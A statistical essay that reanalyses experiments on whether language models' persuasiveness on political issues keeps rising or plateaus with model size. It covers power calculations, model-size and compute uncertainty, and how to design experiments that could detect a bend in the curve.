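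An estimate of the bend draws on models of all sizes. Using the reconstructed list of model sizes, the estimate's variance is about 2.6 times what it would be if answers were independent. Dividing the improvement in fit by this factor roughly corrects for the difference, reducing the improvement from 11.4 to 4.4. After the AIC penalty of 2, the log-logistic curve's lead is about 2.4 points instead of 9.4, which corresponds to odds of about three to one in its favor.

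The same correction applies to the BIC. Counting 24 models instead of 19,490 people lowers its penalty from 9.9 to ln 24 = 3.2, which leaves the flattening curve ahead by 1.2. The AIC and BIC then give similar, weak evidence of flattening.

The correction depends on the estimate of how much models differ, which has a wide interval (0.11 to 1.77 pp). The corrected AIC lead would be almost 6 points at the lower end and 0.3 at the upper end. The calculation also ignores the clustering of readers in ten issues. Accounting for it would lower the lead further if the shape of the curve differs between issues.

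Prediction errors are less vulnerable to this problem, but they can't differ much between curves. Even the true curve would miss a left-out model's average, because that average contains sampling error. If the published figure is an average of absolute errors, sampling alone would produce an error of about 1.0 points, and chance differences between messages and models would raise it to 1.4. If it is a root mean square, the corresponding numbers are 1.4 and 1.8. The best curves in the table, and the log-linear one, therefore predict about as well as any curve could. A difference of 0.07 points between two curves is almost no evidence of which is right.

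### The quadratic and cubic tests

The other approach stays within the meta-regression and adds a term to the straight line:

effect = a + b × x + c × x²

Here x is again the logarithm of model size. The line is straight if c is zero and bends downward if c is negative, as it would on the way to a plateau. A second version also includes x³, which allows the curve to bend one way and then the other, like an S.

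Neither term was significant, and these were the preprint's only tests of the curve's shape. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that the more flexible curves predict persuasiveness better than a straight line. That conclusion is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the relationship is linear.

The meta-regression allows for clustering, unlike the person-level likelihood. This largely explains why the same data yield a non-significant bend in the meta-regression and an AIC difference of 9.4 in the person-level analysis.

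### How much power these tests had

We can calculate the chance that a quadratic test detects a plateau. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the models are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis and that their effects are estimated with equal precision. Let z be a model's position on that axis, rescaled to run from −1 for the smallest model to 1 for the largest. The persuasive effect rises by s per unit of z until z = c, then stays flat.

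A straight line fitted to such data still slopes upward, though less steeply than s, because it averages over the rising and the flat part. The fitted quadratic coefficient is

curvature = −(15/32) × s × (1 − c²)²

The factor (1 − c²)² shrinks quickly as the plateau moves towards either end. The quadratic term also has a larger standard error than the slope. With N models and an error of e for each, the standard error is 3.35 × e/√N for the quadratic term and 1.73 × e/√N for the slope.

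| | Flat from halfway (c = 0) | Flat from three quarters (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best straight line | 0.50 s | 0.84 s |
| Size of the curvature | 0.47 s | 0.26 s |
| Slope in standard errors | 0.289 × s√N/e | 0.487 × s√N/e |
| Curvature in standard errors | 0.140 × s√N/e | 0.079 × s√N/e |
| Ratio of the last two, squared | 4.3 | 38 |

The bottom row shows how many times as much information the study needs to find the bend as to find the slope. If all the error came from sampling people, the number of participants would have to grow by the same factor, which is about four for an early plateau and about 38 for a late one.

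In the 24-model experiment, the slope was 4.05 standard errors from zero. If the true curve went flat halfway, the curvature would be 4.05/√4.3, or about 1.96 standard errors, which is roughly the threshold for significance, so the test would detect the plateau about half the time. For the late plateau, the curvature would be 0.65 standard errors and the power about 10%, just above the 5% false-positive rate.

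This calculation makes two simplifications. First, it treats the models as evenly spaced, but many had around 7 billion parameters and a few were much smaller or much larger, which makes curvature easier to detect. Second, it assumes that differences between the ten issues, which cause most of the error in the slope, add just as much error to the curvature. They may add less, because the gain from larger models could vary between issues while the curve flattens at the same size on all of them. The next table repeats the calculation with the reconstructed sizes, first with the cautious assumption about issues and then with the most favourable one.

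| Where the rise stops | Even spacing, cautious | Actual sizes, cautious | Actual sizes, same bend on every issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, at about 4.6 billion parameters | 50% | 73% | over 99% |
| Three quarters along, at about 37 billion | 10% | 15% | 38% |

Depending on the issues, the non-significant result could be fairly strong or only weak evidence against the early plateau, a curve that goes flat at 4.6 billion parameters. The test is poor at detecting the late plateau under every assumption. A straight line would give a non-significant result 95% of the time, and the late plateau would give one between 62% and 90% of the time, so the result favours the line by a factor of 1.5 at most.

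A late plateau is also the one forecasters care about. They want to know whether persuasion stops growing near the largest models, since nobody expects it to have stopped at 4.6 billion parameters. The quadratic test is least able to detect a plateau in that range of large models.

A plateau is hard to tell from a steady rise because a straight line fits both fairly closely. Suppose the effect goes flat at 37 billion parameters and the average slope is still 1.26 pp per unit. At 300 billion, the two commercial models would be 3.2 pp less persuasive than if the rise had continued. But including them flattens a straight line fitted to all 24 models, so they would fall only 1.8 pp below it. Every other model would lie within 1 pp of the line. The estimate for a commercial model has a standard error of about 1.3 pp once we include chance differences between messages and models.

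### What unlimited participants would achieve

Unlimited participants and issues would eliminate sampling error and the variation due to which messages and issues the researchers picked. Differences between the models themselves would remain, with a standard deviation of 0.98 pp. With the actual model sizes, a late plateau would then produce curvature 2.9 standard errors from zero, and power would rise to about 84%.

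The power would be only 37% if models differ by 1.77 pp, the upper end of the published interval. More than nine tenths of the signal would also come from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the only models well beyond 37 billion parameters. Their sizes are unknown, and their developers trained them in ways that the researchers could not match. This training could make the data look just like a plateau by making both models a little less persuasive, or hide a real plateau by making both more persuasive, however many people took part.

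### Looking for a breakpoint

A quadratic curve bends gradually over its whole length, so it is poorly suited to detecting a sudden plateau. An alternative is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and test whether their slopes differ.

Knowing from theory where the break should be would increase power slightly. In the evenly spaced case with the cautious assumption, power would rise from 50% to 53% for a break halfway along, and from 10% to 12% for one at three quarters. The quadratic loses little power by not using the break's location, because the main difficulty is the small number of models beyond the break.

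In practice, nobody knows where the slope changes, so researchers try many possible breakpoints and keep the one with the largest change. A large bend is more likely to turn up by chance when many breakpoints are tried, which makes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors too lenient. By Davies's approximation, a standard upper bound for this kind of search, scanning the middle half of the size range raises the threshold to about 2.4. Power then falls to roughly 40% for the halfway plateau and stays close to the false alarm rate for the late one. Researchers who pick the breakpoint by eye and then use the ordinary threshold will too often find plateaus that aren't there.

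A related method, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's two-lines test, checks whether a relationship is U-shaped or inverted-U-shaped. Many studies claim a U shape because a quadratic term is significant, but a curve that merely flattens can also produce a significant quadratic term. Simonsohn's test fits separate lines on either side of a breakpoint and requires both slopes to be significant and have opposite signs. In AI persuasion research, it could show that the largest models are *less* persuasive than medium ones. If persuasion had plateaued instead, the second slope should be zero.

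To support a plateau, the second line would have to pass an equivalence test. That line is fitted to the five models, out of 24, with more than 37 billion parameters. Even if it were flat, its slope would have a standard error of about 1.7 pp per tenfold increase in size, before allowing for differences between issues. The 90% interval would run from about −2.9 to 2.9 pp, which reaches the average slope for the whole experiment, so the data could not rule out that persuasion was still rising at its usual rate.

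### The flexible curve in the UK experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues planned in advance how they would test the curve's shape in the UK conversation experiments. They fitted a straight line and a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM has no fixed formula, so it is suitable when researchers don't know what kind of bend to expect. It joins short curved pieces into a smooth line and penalises wiggles, so it can come out almost straight if the data show no clear bend.

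They then compared the straight line and the GAM by how well each predicted data it had not seen. The procedure leaves out one estimated effect at a time, fits the curve to the rest, and records the log of the probability density that the fitted curve gives to the left-out value. The sum of these logs is the expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD), and higher is better. They kept the straight line unless the GAM was significantly better.

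The supplement contains the results for each group of models.

| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | Difference in ELPD | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | 12 | GAM | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| All | 22 | Line | 0.51 | 2.54 |

The researchers' rule selects the line in all three groups. Among the chat-tuned models, which give the cleanest test of scale, it does so only because it requires the curve (a GAM) to predict significantly better than the line. The curve is 1.9 standard errors ahead, just short of significance, and it gave the left-out effects a combined density about 12 times as high as the line did (e^2.48). A rule that kept the curve unless the line was significantly better would have selected the curve for these models.

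There are also reasons to doubt the advantage. A standard error calculated from 12 values is very rough. Two of the ten chat-tuned models appear twice, so when the procedure leaves out one estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, the other stays in the data, and a flexible curve can bend towards it. Leaving out whole models, as in the 24-model experiment, would have been a stricter test.

The straight line outperforms the GAM more clearly among the developer post-trained models, by 2.6 standard errors, but this doesn't show that their true trend is straight. With ten widely scattered estimates, a flexible curve partly fits the noise and predicts new values worse, even when the true trend is curved. The GAM used the equivalent of 5.4 fitted quantities, compared with 4.0 for the line, and there was little to gain from the extra flexibility. For all models together, the difference is a fifth of its standard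 error and favours neither.

The GAM probably picked up a shallower slope at higher compute, which appears when we split the ten chat-tuned models from the first study in half by training compute. An unweighted line through the five smallest, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-14B, rises by 2.7 pp per tenfold increase in compute. A line through the five largest, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, rises by 1.6 pp. The difference of 1.1 pp has a standard error of roughly 0.7, so it could be due to chance, as could the GAM's advantage.

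The slope for the larger half has a standard error of about 0.5 and is clearly above zero on these ten issues. If the curve bends, it has slowed but not gone flat up to Llama 3.1 405B. An early plateau would also have been fairly easy to detect. The slope for chat-tuned models was 8.7 standard errors from zero, ignoring differences between issues. If the models were evenly spaced, a quadratic test would then have about 99% power to detect a plateau that starts halfway along the range, but only 29% for one that starts three quarters of the way along, at around 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Only one of the ten models, Llama 3.1 405B, is clearly beyond that point.

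## How the smallest and largest models decide the curve

A fitted curve depends most on the models at the two ends of the size range. Statisticians measure this pull as leverage. If a model's estimated effect rises by 1 pp, the fitted curve at that model's size rises by a fraction of a point, and that fraction is the model's leverage. For a straight line through the 24 models, all weighted equally, it is

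leverage = 1/24 + (xᵢ − x̄)² / 105

where xᵢ − x̄ is again the model's distance from the average log size and 105 is the spread of sizes. A quadratic curve has a third term, which raises the leverage of the end points further.

| Model | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus (each) | 0.18 | 0.36 |

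The comparison of five curves used individual readers' answers, so models with more readers had more weight. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M had less than 4% of the readers of AI messages but supply about 40% of the information about a quadratic bend, because few other models are close to their size. The two commercial models had 25% of the readers and supply about 26% of the information. The other 20 models supply the remaining third.

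A model's high leverage does no harm if researchers know its size and it differs from the others only in size. Neither end of the range meets both conditions. The smallest models often failed to write a usable argument, and only OpenAI and Anthropic know the sizes of the two largest.

### Models that could not do the task

To measure basic competence, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for mostly correct English, one for staying on the assigned issue and one for arguing for the assigned side. They call the total, from 0 to 3, the task completion score. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages independently and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4's scores matched the final human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score all the messages.

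Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. Between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. One reason may be that messages arguing for the wrong side cancel out good ones. If 20 of a model's 30 messages move readers 6 pp in the intended direction and the other 10 move them 6 pp in the opposite direction, the average effect is only 2 pp.

Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models had a perfect 3. When the researchers added the score to their main regression, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while the score remained a significant predictor. We would expect this if size helps mainly by making models competent enough to do the task.

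A non-significant slope can still be sizeable, though. The score and model size rise together, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate. If they correlate at 0.7, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.32 to about 0.36 pp per unit of natural logarithm, and a remaining slope half as steep as the original would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

The task completion score may also reflect other abilities. A model that stays on topic probably also picks better arguments, which the researchers did not measure. Randomly assigning participants to models does not rule this out, because the researchers could not randomize the models' competence. In the preprint's abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for larger models' persuasive advantage". The published version says only that it may do so, and warns that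 the experiment was not designed to test this.

### Does a perfect score imply a plateau?

The commercial models' perfect scores could be evidence for a plateau regardless of which curve fits best. If larger models persuade better only because they do the task more reliably, then increasing a model's size won't make it more persuasive once it does the task every time.

This argument depends on the word "only", and the evidence for "only" is weak. The three criteria are also easy to meet. A dull message and a brilliant one both score 3 if they are legible, on topic and on the right side, so a model with a perfect score may still be able to improve its arguments.

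The UK conversation experiments suggest that persuasiveness can keep rising with model size even after models can complete the basic task. Among models given identical further training, the effect rose from 5.44 pp for Qwen1.5-7B to 8.70 pp for Llama 3.1 405B, although basic competence was probably no longer the main obstacle for either. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations with more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, while those selected as most persuasive contained 22.1, so most models had room to add many more. However, the number of claims may be a stand-in for other qualities, and a short written message has less space for facts. The task completion ceiling removes one reason to expect further growth, but it doesn't show that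 growth will stop.

### The check without Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M was unusual even among the small models, and readers were much more likely to recognise its messages as written by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their main analysis without it and reached the same conclusion about the slope.

Leaving the model out is a useful check on the slope, because it reduces the spread of sizes from 105 to about 84 and so increases the part of the standard error that comes from readers, messages and models by only 12%. The check provides little evidence about the shape of the curve, because it covered the straight-line analysis and not the comparison with S-shaped curves. Pythia-160M and the other small models also stayed in the data, and some of them probably had trouble with the task too.

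### A floor or a ceiling

The effect must level off somewhere near the bottom of the tested range. If it kept following a straight line on the logarithmic axis, it would eventually turn negative, meaning that messages push readers away from the position, which is implausible for a model that mostly writes nonsense. The fitted line reaches zero at about 390 million parameters if the average effect of 5.77 pp belongs to a model with 37.9 billion parameters, as published, and at about 64 million if it belongs to the average of the logarithms.

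This floor could explain why the log-logistic curve fitted best. If persuasiveness jumps when models become coherent and then rises slowly but steadily, the data will be steep on the left and shallower on the right. The upper half of a log-logistic curve has a similar shape because it approaches a ceiling, so it can fit such data even if persuasiveness never levels off. This explanation is an inference that the researchers did not test.

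The log-logistic curve improved the fit by 11.4 points over the straight line. By a rough calculation, a quadratic bend would improve the fit by the same amount if the two commercial models were 2.9 percentage points below a line through the other models, or if the two smallest Pythia models were 6.3 percentage points below that line.

The second case is possible. The researchers estimate a ceiling of about 12 pp, and their log-logistic curve still rises by 1.25 pp beyond 300 billion parameters, so the commercial models' effect on that curve is at most about 10.7 pp. If their effect is 10.5 pp and the two smallest models have none, a line 6.3 pp above the smallest models rises by about 1.2 pp per tenfold increase in size. That is less than half the published slope of 2.9 pp, but it isn't a plateau. If the coherent models instead gain 2.9 pp per tenfold increase, the smallest models can't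 be far enough below the line to explain the result, and some of the bend must come from larger models.

Since the data and code are public, anyone could test this by refitting both curves without the models that scored below 2.5 on task completion. The bend comes from the larger models if it stays about as large, and from the smallest models if it disappears. The AIC difference alone would not distinguish between these cases, because removing the smallest models also removes much of the information about any bend, so the difference would probably shrink either way. A second refit could keep all 24 models and give the log-logistic curve a fourth parameter for its lower limit, so that it could fit both a floor and a ceiling.

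### Two models of unknown size

The slope barely depends on the assumption that both commercial models have 300 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the main analysis with values up to and beyond 1 trillion and got similar results. This is unsurprising because, if all the effects lay exactly on the fitted line, assuming 1.7 trillion parameters for both models would lower the slope only from 1.26 to about 1.09 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count.

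The shape of the curve is much more sensitive to these guesses about model size. In an invented example, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have effects of 3, 6 and 9 pp, a gain of 3 pp per tenfold increase. A fourth, commercial model has 1 trillion parameters, but the researchers have to guess its size.

| What truly happens beyond 100 billion | Effect of the fourth model | Assumed size | Apparent gain per tenfold increase beyond 100 billion |
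|---|---|---|---|
| The rise continues at 3 pp | 12 pp | 1 trillion (correct) | 3.0 pp |
| The rise continues at 3 pp | 12 pp | 10 trillion (too high) | 1.5 pp |
| The rise slows to 1.5 pp | 10.5 pp | 1 trillion (correct) | 1.5 pp |
| The rise slows to 1.5 pp | 10.5 pp | 300 billion (too low) | 3.1 pp |

Guessing too high a position for the model on the horizontal axis makes a steady rise look like it is levelling off, and guessing too low hides a real slowdown. Testing more participants would not correct this error.

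In the 24-model experiment, the log-logistic curve fit better than the straight line by 9.4 AIC points with both commercial models set at 300 billion parameters. With both set at 1.7 trillion, the S-shaped curves fit better than the alternatives by about 15 to 25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that their result is robust.

The curve's lead over the straight line holds up for guesses above 300 billion parameters, but some of the larger lead comes from the guess itself. Raising a model's assumed size from 300 billion to 1.7 trillion parameters increases the straight line's predicted effect for that model by 2.2 percentage points. If persuasion followed the line and both models had 300 billion parameters, the wrong guess alone would make a curve fit about 6 points better. The earlier correction for shared readers also reduces a lead of 15 to 25 points to roughly 4 to 8.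 A lead of that size is fairly good evidence for flattening, but only if the higher guess is right.

The 1.7 trillion figure may overstate GPT-4's size, because the experiment measures size by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each piece of text it processes. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and the leaks described GPT-4 as one of them. If so, 1.7 trillion is its total, and its active count could be close to 300 billion or lower. If both commercial models had only 100 billion active parameters, the straight line would predict an effect 1.4 pp lower for each, and much of the apparent flattening would disappear.

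The researchers think it unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic deliberately trained its model to be less persuasive, because this would probably also harm related skills such as creative writing. They would expect a developer to train a model to refuse political persuasion instead, but both models complied with every request.

They also ran a pilot study with 2,325 participants, in which Meta's own version of Llama-2-7B was not significantly more or less persuasive than three versions they had trained themselves. This is weak evidence that a developer's training makes little difference. If the pilot used the same proportions as the main experiment, each version had about 440 readers, and the smallest detectable gap between two versions was 5.7 pp, as large as the whole effect of a typical AI message.

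### Compute estimates for newer models

For the open-weight models in the UK experiments, training compute is 6 × parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Qwen1.5-0.5B has 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 7.2 × 10²¹ operations.

For the largest commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute. The value for Grok-3, 4.64 × 10²⁶, comes from the research group Epoch AI. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, by ten because industry insiders had suggested that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute. The last step in the curve therefore depends on a round number that insiders suggested informally.

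In the second UK study, GPT-4.5 was 2.97 pp more persuasive than GPT-4o. Using the published compute estimates, that is a gain of 4.0 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 used only a third as much compute as estimated, the gain would be 11 pp per tenfold increase. The slope through all three developer-trained models in that study is about 1.4 pp under either assumption, because it depends mostly on the gap between GPT-3.5 and the other two.

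Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by such factors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

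*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, gives an idea of the size of the error. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he worked out what their design might be if the true number were a quarter of that. At the pooled UK slope of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold error corresponds to about 1 pp of persuasion.

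Kaplan's statement is about Claude models, none of which were in the UK experiments. If estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are also too high, both models are plotted too far to the right on the curve, and persuasion at the top is rising faster than it appears to.

Even exact compute figures would not fully measure what a commercial model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports two of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The evaluation settings differed between models, so small gaps on this index mean little. Still, later training can raise a model's abilities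 without moving it far along the horizontal axis of a persuasion curve.

### What each curve predicts

Hackenburg and colleagues extended their curves from 300 billion to 3 trillion and 30 trillion parameters to show what flattening would mean for future models. The table adds two calculations, one using the slope from their main analysis and one using the slow, steady rise that would remain if the floor explained the whole bend.

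| Curve | Gain from 300 billion to 3 trillion | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic (published) | less than 1 pp | 1.25 pp |
| Slow rise above a floor (calculated) | 1.2 pp | 2.4 pp |
| Power law (published) | – | perhaps as much as 5 pp |
| Log-linear (calculated) | 2.9 pp | 5.8 pp |

The log-linear gain to 30 trillion is 1.26 × ln 100, or about 5.8 pp. The slope's confidence interval puts this gain between 3.0 and 8.6 pp, which excludes the log-logistic prediction. But that interval assumes the line stays straight, and the two curves differ on whether it does.

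The power law predicts a smaller gain than the straight line here because the two numbers come from different analyses. In the individual answers, a gain of 5 pp over a hundredfold increase implies an average slope of about 1.1 pp per unit of natural logarithm, compared with 1.26 pp in the meta-regression.

The 12 pp ceiling applies to single written messages from models not trained to persuade, and the researchers note that such training could raise it. They also point out that the difference between 1 and 5 points can decide an election.

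The data support the lower forecast only modestly. After correction for shared readers, the odds favoured the log-logistic curve over the straight line by about three to one. Weighting the two predictions by these odds gives an expected gain of 2.4 pp at 30 trillion parameters. The uncorrected AIC odds of 110 to one would give 1.3 pp, almost the same as the log-logistic curve alone predicts.

A model with 30 trillion parameters is also far off, because it would need 10,000 times the compute of a 300-billion-parameter model if developers increased the training text in proportion. A 3-trillion-parameter model would need 100 times the compute, but at that size the log-linear and log-logistic predictions differ by only about 2 percentage points.

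## Designing an experiment that could find a bend

Nobody can test a model with 30 trillion parameters yet, so evidence about the curve's shape has to come from existing models. A new experiment could detect a bend among them more reliably than the 24-model experiment could. Most of the improvement would come from choosing different models and issues, with less coming from recruiting more people.

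### Which sizes to test

Suppose researchers can test 24 models with 1 billion to 300 billion parameters. They leave out smaller models, which often fail to write a usable argument. A small pre-test of task completion would show whether 1 billion is the right lower limit.

To estimate a slope, researchers should put half the models at each end of the size range and none in between. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) explains that a slope estimate becomes more precise as the treatment varies more, and that using only the two extremes gives the most variation. But a straight line fits any two points, so this design can't detect a bend. Detecting a bend takes at least three sizes, and detecting an S-shape takes at least four.

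The best split for detecting a bend is a quarter of the models at each end of the size range and half in the middle, at about 17 billion parameters, which is halfway along the logarithmic axis. The test compares the middle group with the average of the two end groups, and it is most precise when the middle has as many models as the two ends combined.

The table shows how much information each design gives, relative to the best design for that purpose. The first four rows follow List and colleagues, and we calculated the last.

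| Share of models at the small, middle and large size | Slope | Bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 50% | 100% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 89% |
| 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 75% | 75% |
| 24 evenly spaced sizes | 36% | 42% |

List and colleagues' students usually suggest an even spread, but this design is poor at detecting both slopes and bends. It would need 2.4 times as many models and participants to match the best design for detecting a bend.

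These figures assume a curve that bends gradually. If it goes flat at a particular size, the best place for the middle group depends on where that happens. The statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a general criterion in 1975, called T-optimality, which Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, explain and extend. Researchers assume that one curve is true and choose the sizes at which even the best-fitting version of the rival curve misses it by the most. They maximise

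the minimum, over all versions of the rival, of Σ wᵢ × (true(xᵢ) − rival(xᵢ))²

where wᵢ is the share of models at size xᵢ.

For example, suppose persuasion rises by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in size up to 17 billion parameters and then goes flat. With a quarter of the models at 1 billion, half at 17 billion and a quarter at 300 billion, the best straight line misses each group by 0.9 pp. If the curve instead goes flat at 72 billion, three quarters of the way along the axis, the criterion puts 3 models at 1 billion, 12 at 72 billion and 9 at 300 billion, and the line misses each group by 0.7 pp.

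The choice of sizes can greatly affect power. Dette and colleagues simulated a test for an S-shaped departure from a straight line, with 48 observations in each design. For the largest departure they tried, the T-optimal design had 90% power, and a design with 12 observations at each of four evenly spaced points had 64%.

This approach only finds the best design if researchers already know the true curve. If they put the middle group at 72 billion parameters but the curve goes flat at 17 billion, they measure a bend only half as large as they would have with the middle group at 17 billion. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) describes the same problem for saturating curves and shows that a design chosen for how well it performs in the worst case is much safer. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) averages over many possible curves instead. In its example from drug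 research, the best design had four doses, including the lowest and highest, when uncertainty about the curve was small, and five or six when it was larger.

Researchers who don't know where persuasion might level off could therefore test six models at each of four sizes, such as 1, 17, 72 and 300 billion parameters.

### What dose-finding trials can teach

Drug developers have a similar problem when they look for the right dose, because a trial can include only a few doses and the shape of the response is uncertain. *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) describes a method for such trials called MCP-Mod ("multiple comparison procedure – modelling"). Researchers list candidate curves before the trial, then test whether the data show a trend, correcting for trying several curves. They drop the curves that aren't significant and either pick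 the best of the rest or average over them.

The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) endorsed the method. It requires at least four doses, including the placebo, to fit a curve. It also mentions the applicants' rule of thumb of four to seven active doses spanning more than a tenfold range, and three to seven candidate shapes. A reviewer at the US drug regulator, the FDA, found that power was 14 percentage points lower when the true shape was not among the candidates. Power also fell when a trial spread the same number of patients over more doses, probably because fewer patients received the most informative doses.

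Persuasion researchers can't simply copy MCP-Mod, because its significance test only checks whether there is any response. The slope in the 24-model experiment was four standard errors from zero, so a line, a plateau and an S-shape would probably all pass. The useful parts of MCP-Mod are fixing the list of curves in advance and averaging over those that fit about equally well. The European Medicines Agency warns that a sample large enough to detect a response is usually unsuitable for estimating its shape, and the same applies to detecting a slope and finding a bend.

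Drug developers also have the advantage of knowing more about the curve's likely shape. The FDA review cites an analysis of 33 drugs in which one type of saturating curve adequately described all but one. Research on persuasion has nothing comparable.

### Several models at each size

Language models of the same size differ in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 0.98 pp in the 24-model experiment. With only one model each at 1, 17 and 300 billion parameters, these differences alone would give the estimated bend a standard error of 0.98 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 1.2 pp, however many people took part. A plateau from 17 billion parameters would produce a bend of 1.8 pp, so the power to detect it could not exceed about 32%.

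Each size therefore needs several models, ideally with the same training, but such models are hard to find. In the UK conversation experiments, the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained identically came from only two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1. Even within a family, the original training differs. The three smallest Qwen1.5 models were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 4 trillion, and the one with 72 billion on 3 trillion.

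A partial solution is to estimate the bend within each family, so that a family whose models are all unusually persuasive doesn't distort the curve. Llama 3.1 suits this because its 70-billion-parameter model is near the midpoint between the 8- and 405-billion-parameter models on a log scale. If persuasion rose by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters and went flat at 70 billion, the bend across the three models would be 1.22 pp. Differences between models would give this estimate a standard error of 1.20 pp. Reaching 80% power would take about eight such families, even with unlimited participants. If models within a family differ only half as much, two families would be enough, so measuring this variation would be a useful first step.

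Only a developer could test its largest unreleased models against smaller ones with the same training.

### More issues and new text for every participant

Most of the uncertainty about the slope in the 24-model experiment came from having only ten issues. Spreading the same participants over 100 issues, with three messages per model on each, would cut that part of the variance to a tenth. The variance would then be 0.0076 from issues, 0.0151 from participants, 0.0091 from models and 0.0004 from messages. This gives a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.32 in the original design. Even with unlimited issues, the standard error would fall only to about 0.16.

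In the previous cautious calculation for evenly spaced models, this change raises the power to detect a plateau starting halfway along the range from 50% to about 92%. If the plateau starts three quarters of the way along, power rises only from 10% to about 21%, because adding issues doesn't put any more models beyond the point where the curve goes flat.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) cover power in experiments with more than one random factor, such as when both the participants and the items they respond to are sampled from larger populations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 issues and let only the average attitude vary from issue to issue. This was reasonable for comparing versions of a warning, but a scaling experiment also has to let the gain from size vary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and point out that their results apply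 only to such issues. Drawing issues at random from a broad list, such as the 707 in the UK experiments, would produce smaller effects, but the results would apply more widely.

The number of messages per model is easier to increase. If each of a model's 812 participants reads a different message, the standard error from chance differences between messages falls from 0.62 pp to 3.42/√812, or 0.12 pp. Live conversations automatically give each participant new text.

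But conversations also let models write different amounts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay. Limiting them to the length and speed of elite human debaters, about 50 words every 92 seconds, reduced persuasion by 4.2 pp. If larger models write more, an effect of length could look like an effect of model size in a conversation experiment.

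Telling models to write a certain number of words didn't work reliably, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day:

new target = (desired average − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the data already collected. If the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 halfway through, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. A scaling experiment could use this method to match reply length across models. It would then measure only the effect of model size at a fixed length, though, and larger models may persuade better partly by fitting in more information. It would make sense to run the main experiment without a length limit and add a smaller experiment with one.

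### Several conversations per person

The number of people on a survey platform is limited, but each person can talk with more than one model. The pooled attitude analysis in the expert-persuader experiments covers 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, about four each. The researchers recruited as many people as the platform, schedule and budget allowed, rather than using a power calculation to set the sample size.

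How much the extra conversations help depends on what researchers want to estimate. For an average effect, List and colleagues give the usual correction, which is to divide the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers after accounting for other predictors. With four conversations per person and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 16,088 conversations are equivalent to about 12,400 from separate people.

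Comparisons between models don't have this problem. If someone tends to agree with any chatbot, that raises the measured effect of every model they talk to, so it largely cancels when the models are compared. With random assignment and the same ρ, four conversations per person give about 3% more information on differences between models than the same number of conversations with separate people. A bend is a difference between models, so repeated conversations are a good way to look for one.

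The main risk is carry-over, when one conversation affects the next. A participant who has just argued with a very persuasive model might be tired or more suspicious of the next one. Hackenburg and colleagues used a different issue for each session within a study and measured attitudes before every conversation. Their regression included the number of earlier conversations and allowed for lasting differences between people. They also confirmed that AI was more persuasive than humans when they analyzed only each participant's first session.

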